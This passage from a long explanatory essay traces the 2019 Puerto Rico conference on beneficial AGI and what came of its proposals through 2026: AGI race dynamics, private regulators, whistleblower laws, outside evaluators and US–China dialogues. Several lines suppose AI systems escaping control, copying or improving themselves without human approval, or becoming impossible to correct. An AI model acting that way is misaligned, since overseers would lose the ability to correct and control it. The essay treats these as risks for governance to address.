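- **Joint research on technical safety.** He listed seven existing partnerships, such as those between MIT and SenseTime and between Berkeley and Huawei. He described them only as research, so they show that Chinese and foreign institutions could work together, but not that they were working on safety.
- **Industry alliances.** Baidu had joined the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits founded in the United States, which hoped to recruit more Chinese members.
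- **Research communities.** Chinese and foreign scientists already wrote many leading papers together, and Tse wanted to build on those friendships and shared methods.
- **Shared ethical principles.** Several Chinese lists already mentioned safety. Tencent's included a precautionary principle that any future AGI should serve the interests of humanity.

He suggested a Track II dialogue on AGI safety between China and the United States as a topic for further work. Such a dialogue consists of unofficial talks between experts, held alongside or in place of diplomacy. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Ó hÉigeartaigh later cited the Pugwash conferences as a precedent. American and Soviet scientists shared their views there throughout the Cold War, even when their governments seemed very far from trusting each other. These experts cannot commit their governments, so the talks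 achieve little unless officials listen to them. But Tse's quotations help here because they show which people in China might be worth inviting.

### Competitions today and a race for AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh began with two quotations about leading in AI, the Chinese one and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader would rule the world. He then distinguished a possible AGI race from today's competitions, in which countries publish strategies, companies compete for researchers and customers, and armies look for military uses. The leaders of these contests change, and someone who loses one can win another. He worried that these contests might concentrate power but acknowledged that competition can drive innovation.

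AGI was still speculative in January 2019. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the competition might change if AGI came to seem imminent. He asked whether there might then be no room for many winners, and whether the first developer might gain a lead that nobody could challenge. He added that "beliefs matter".

A made-up example shows why. Two equally matched laboratories can each be careful or rush. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, but a laboratory that rushes alone has a 90% chance. Each laboratory that rushes adds a 10% risk of a disaster in which both would lose 100 points. Whatever the other laboratory does, rushing therefore raises a laboratory's chance of winning by 40 percentage points and its expected loss from a disaster by 10 points.

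If both believe that winning brings a temporary lead worth 10 points, rushing gains them only 4 and they will be careful. If they believe that winning with the same technology brings an unassailable lead worth 100, rushing gains them 40 and both will rush. Each can then expect 30 points on average, compared with 50 if both were careful. Economists call this second case a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this structure as a central assumption of the argument for racing and disputes that assumption.

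Ó hÉigeartaigh said that a race might damage safety, fair use of the technology, the sharing of expertise, and peace. He also asked what would happen if somebody won, because even a very careful winner could have too much power.

He had already made a fuller argument with the philosopher Stephen Cave in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. A real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. The narrative can do harm before any race exists, because people who think their rivals are racing have a reason to start. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration, and asked what researchers could do. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, builds on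 their paper and links the race to "a climate of recklessness" whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

Ó hÉigeartaigh differed most from Dafoe in his emphasis on rhetoric, which he put first on his list of things to work on now. Dafoe dealt mainly with incentives, which remain whatever people call them. Better language would help if the race is mostly a misunderstanding. It would help much less if the first developer really could gain an unassailable lead, and a government that banned the word "race" might then plan for it badly. Warning about an AGI race is also awkward, because explaining the danger requires saying how much the winner might gain. Ó hÉigeartaigh's last question was "How do we talk about an AGI race?", and he did not answer it in the slides.

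His ideal was a safe and controlled global project, with everyone trusting that they would share in the benefits. He asked for models of a joint development project and of a global agreement on benefits, and he asked what would be "good enough" if the ideal proved impossible. A joint project would stop its members from racing each other, but outsiders could still race against it, and someone would have to control the result.

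An agreement to share benefits would make the prize for winning smaller, but its effect would depend on who receives the money. In the example above, a winner that gave half of its 100 points to the rest of the world would keep 50, and a laboratory would still gain by rushing. If the winner gave that half to the losing laboratory, the two would end up equal and neither would have a reason to rush. The windfall clause is closer to the first arrangement. Both arrangements would work less well if the prize were military or political power, which is harder to share than money.

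### The debate, the panels and the vote

Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke after a 40-minute "friendly debate" on the best scenario for AGI's emergence and early use. Helen Toner of FHI, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI and Miles Brundage of OpenAI took part, and Anthony Aguirre moderated. No public source appears to record which scenario any of them preferred.

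Three half-hour panels dealt with cooperation and governance:

| Panel | Question | Speakers | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 17:10 | Where could governments cooperate, and are there globally shared goals? | Jason Matheny, Charlotte Stix, Cyrus Hodes, Bing Song | Danit Gal |
| Sunday, 17:55 | Where could academics and companies cooperate? | Jason Si, Francesca Rossi, Andrey Ustyuzhanin, Martina Kunz, Teddy Collins | Brian Tse |
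| Monday, 9:45 | What laws, regulations, institutions and agreements do we need? | Wendell Wallach, Nicolas Miailhe, Helen Toner, Jeff Cao | Tim Hwang |

Gronlund published no transcripts or summaries with the videos, so the written record contains the questions but not the answers. Each speaker had at most six or seven minutes, enough to name an opportunity but hardly enough to work out an agreement. Si of Tencent and Collins of DeepMind, both on the second panel, worked for companies building advanced AI in China and Britain. OpenAI had no speaker on any of the three panels.

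*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper from July 2019, answers the second panel's question more fully. It treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company would be willing to take care if it expected the others to do the same. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other, all gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if others fail to reciprocate, and gain little by cheating. For instance, two laboratories could limit their losses by exchanging safety results one at a time and stopping as soon as one held something back. It is much harder to arrange product delays this way, because a company may lose its lead before it learns that its rival has cheated.

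The electronic vote on the action items came at 11:10 on Monday, after a student panel on technical safety, and Gronlund scheduled twenty minutes for it. It is unclear from the programme whether the ballot contained only the ten proposals in Cussins's summary or also ideas from the technical sessions and the morning's panels. The ballot, the number of votes and the result do not seem to be public.

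## What became of the proposals, 2019 to 2026

FLI published joint statements after its 2015 and 2017 meetings, but it does not seem to have published one after the 2019 meeting in Puerto Rico. Gronlund posted 21 videos and 15 sets of slides, and Kumar (2019), in *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter*, announced a podcast episode that FLI had recorded at the meeting. Neither mentioned a letter or a list of principles for outsiders to sign.

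### What came directly from the meeting

A joint text might have been hard to write, because participants had different reasons for worrying about AGI. Richard Ngo, an engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team, was struck by this at the conference. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could believe without the others:

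- A superintelligent system that pursues a badly specified goal as hard as it can will seize control.
- Even developers who know exactly what they want do not know how to make a system try to do it.
- Competition will punish companies and countries that slow down for safety, until AI systems that nobody can correct control most resources.
- No person or group can safely hold that much power for that long.
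- People may misuse an obedient AGI, or a bug in it may cause a disaster.
- AGI will change the world so much that studying how to steer it is worthwhile, even without a clear idea of the danger.

Ngo took the variety of arguments as weak evidence against them, since people who keep a conclusion while changing their reasons may be rationalising. But he also gave a comparison to nuclear weapons, which he credited to another attendee, Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a person could have feared deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction or political instability, and the overall worry would have been sound. Ngo later decided that several of his six arguments were aspects of a single one.

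The differences affect policy. People persuaded by the argument about competition will want developers to agree not to race, while those who think nobody can safely hold so much power will still worry about who wins, even if the winner develops AGI carefully.

The best record of practical follow-up is a status report by Anthony Aguirre, published in Duettmann and colleagues' account of the Foresight Institute's next meeting, in June 2019. Aguirre counted more than two dozen project ideas from Puerto Rico, so Cussins's ten action items were not the whole list. Three were well developed: a campaign for an international agreement on autonomous weapons, a network for forecasting AI progress, and the windfall clause. Three more had begun but needed people and money. The first would design an institution to spend the windfall. The second would set standards for AI agents that act in a person's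 best interests, as a trustee must. The third was a large government-funded laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, where countries would develop advanced AI for health together instead of racing.

At least a dozen other ideas had no leader or no institution behind them. Aguirre thought the field lacked people able to lead a project, rather than ideas or willing helpers. FLI had a list of over 1,000 prospective volunteers. He also noted that some projects had started before the meeting, so a project's place on his list does not show that the meeting caused it.

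Aguirre's projects and Ngo's post seem to be the only later work with a documented link to the Puerto Rico meeting. The developments below concern the same questions and often involve some of the same people, but no known source traces them to the meeting.

### Private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) develops the idea of private regulators in detail. Gillian Hadfield had attended the Puerto Rico conference, but Jack Clark of OpenAI is not on FLI's list of participants. The paper acknowledges comments from workshops at the University of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and does not mention the FLI conference. Hadfield had already written about private regulation in 2017.

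In their scheme, the government decides what result it wants, and every company in the market must choose and hire a licensed regulator to achieve it. The government then checks the regulators' results. It might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and would not need to know the best way to test a model.

This works only if the result can be measured. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a longer treatment later updated to cover 2025, describes a Chinese standard that shows what a target could look like. The standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Nobody has an equally simple measure of the risk that an AGI escapes control.

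The companies might also capture their regulators. Clark and Hadfield cited the credit rating agencies as a warning. Investors originally paid these agencies to judge how risky a bond was. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, around the time American regulators started to rely heavily on the ratings. The agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. Officials had little power over the agencies' methods and could hardly threaten to stop using them, because so many financial rules depended on their ratings.

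Clark and Hadfield's hopeful example is a scheme for auditing medical device manufacturers. Five countries accept the same private audit, and public officials watch some of the audits. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. An auditor would find it harder to capture five governments than one, but Clark and Hadfield admitted it was too early to know whether the scheme worked.

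How the government pays regulators matters too. If it rewards them only for catching unsafe companies, companies will learn how hard the regulators look and behave just well enough to pass, so a regulator gains little by inventing a better test. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study using game theory, recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. It also raises the possibility that AI companies will buy the regulators. That danger is greatest for the most advanced AI, where a regulator may have only three or four possible customers and depend on each of them.

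American lawmakers took up a related idea in 2026, usually under the name "independent verification organisation". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for such bodies, reported that Virginia's governor had signed a law on them in April and that Connecticut's legislature had passed a pilot scheme. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, described an Illinois law as the only one in the country to require outside audits. CIO Dive reported that California's governor signed two bills on outside assessment in September. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* had described the first bill as voluntary.

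| Place | What lawmakers did in 2026 | Must developers use an outside body? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Ordered a study of verification organisations | No |
| Connecticut | Passed a pilot scheme | No |
| Illinois | Required independent audits under its AI safety law | Yes |
| California | Created a framework for verification organisations and a register of AI auditors | No |
| US Congress | Two members published a draft bill on licensed verification organisations | Yes, if it becomes law |

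The congressional draft is closest to Clark and Hadfield's scheme because it would require large developers to hire a licensed body. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, explains that this body would report violations to the US attorney general and participating states, which could then go to court, so public officials would keep the power to punish. A voluntary scheme like California's is weaker because the developer with the most to hide can opt out.

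### Protection for whistleblowers

Nobody seems to have built the anonymous market for whistleblowing that Cussins listed. Lawmakers have instead tried to protect people who speak up. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell those who use it what is being done about their reports.

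The act's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem would have to rely on more general employment law. US senators introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. But legal protection usually helps only after the employer has retaliated, and a court case may take years.

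### Credible signals of trust

Several people who attended the Puerto Rico conference worked on how a laboratory could prove that it was being careful. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) had 59 authors, including Hadfield, Dafoe, Tse, Toner and Bengio, and began as a project at a San Francisco workshop in April 2019. It dealt with "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for outsiders to check against evidence. "An outside team spent a month trying to break this model, and here are its results" could qualify, but "we take safety seriously" is too vague to check. The paper recommended outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of accidents and more exact reporting of computing power.

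FLI began grading companies in December 2024 with its *AI Safety Index*. The first review panel included Bengio, Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who had all been in Puerto Rico. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D on planning for existential safety. The grades let outsiders compare companies and may embarrass the worst. But the reviewers relied largely on published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so they could not tell whether a company followed its own policies.

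Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, and it gives other evaluators less access. In November, OpenAI (2026) described its own arrangement with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

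These arrangements go well beyond anything on public record in 2019 and come much closer to what Avin's Bob would need to convince his rival that he was really waiting. But the companies chose their evaluators and set the terms. Although a delay of some months might not matter for research, it would matter a great deal for a report on a model about to be deployed.

### Attendees in later posts

Some attendees later held jobs that dealt with these questions in practice. Elizabeth Barnes, who had given Ngo the nuclear comparison, founded METR. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

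Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make profits. They had an interest in defending their decision, but the episode shows that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive may have little effect if employees and investors side with the executive.

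### Talks with China and controls on trade

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several Chinese universities and institutes issued the *Beijing AI Principles*. Yi Zeng, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, led much of the work. The *Beijing AI Principles* encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". Zeng was interested in the subject before the Puerto Rico meeting, since his Future of Life Institute biography already mentions his work on linking and harmonising AI principles. Like the Asilomar list, the Beijing principles gave people a common vocabulary but no means of enforcement.

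Brian Tse's later work followed more directly from his conference talk. At the Foresight meeting in June 2019, he pointed out that more than ten organisations outside China were working on beneficial AGI but few inside it were, and that nothing coordinated Chinese and foreign efforts to reduce the risks. He proposed an initiative to do this. Tse hoped that developers could stay in contact despite tension between their governments, partly because reducing accidents is less controversial than most technology policy. He later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign experts.

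The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the clearest example of the Track II idea. Bengio and Russell convened them with the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, and scientists from China and the West met four times between October 2023 and July 2025. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is more specific than anything in the quotations Tse had collected in 2019, but enforcing it would require someone able to detect a breach.

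The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended licensing to chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies that October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so scientists could probably still share published safety research, but such rules would make it much harder to build a joint laboratory like the one on Aguirre's list.

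### The argument about racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject of race rhetoric in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese race to superintelligence, and that American talk of one could help create it and give companies an excuse to resist regulation. Panellists quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) similarly cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race, although they thought American strategy had to take China into account. *Regulatory Markets* notes that China adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on generative AI in 2023, although many opponents of AI rules say that it will not regulate.

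The best argument on the other side is that a large lead gives the leader time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States needed a healthy lead over China so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment. He also feared what an authoritarian government would do with superintelligence. If Bob's rival were two years behind instead of six months, for example, Bob could finish his year of tests and still release first, and the risk of disaster would fall from 20% to 2%.

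This works only if Bob spends his lead on testing. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, no team held back a system because of imminent safety concerns. Leaders also have trouble measuring their own lead, and a rival who sees it growing has a reason to hurry or to steal the technology. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about China's intentions can go out of date. He said in 2019 that competition might change once AGI seemed imminent, and by late 2026 far more people thought it was imminent.

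Two proposals made on 30 November 2026 were meant not to depend on anyone's lead. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the governments that matter most, since the United States and China are both members. But it usually works by consensus and cannot force its members to keep their promises.

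OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Unlike the promise in OpenAI's Charter, the plan doesn't require any laboratory to stop competing, but all of them must accept the same limits.

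Such an agreement needs a measure that competitors trust. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts each next word of a text, so lower scores are better. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. His reason was presumably that a model can become much better at those tasks without predicting text any better.
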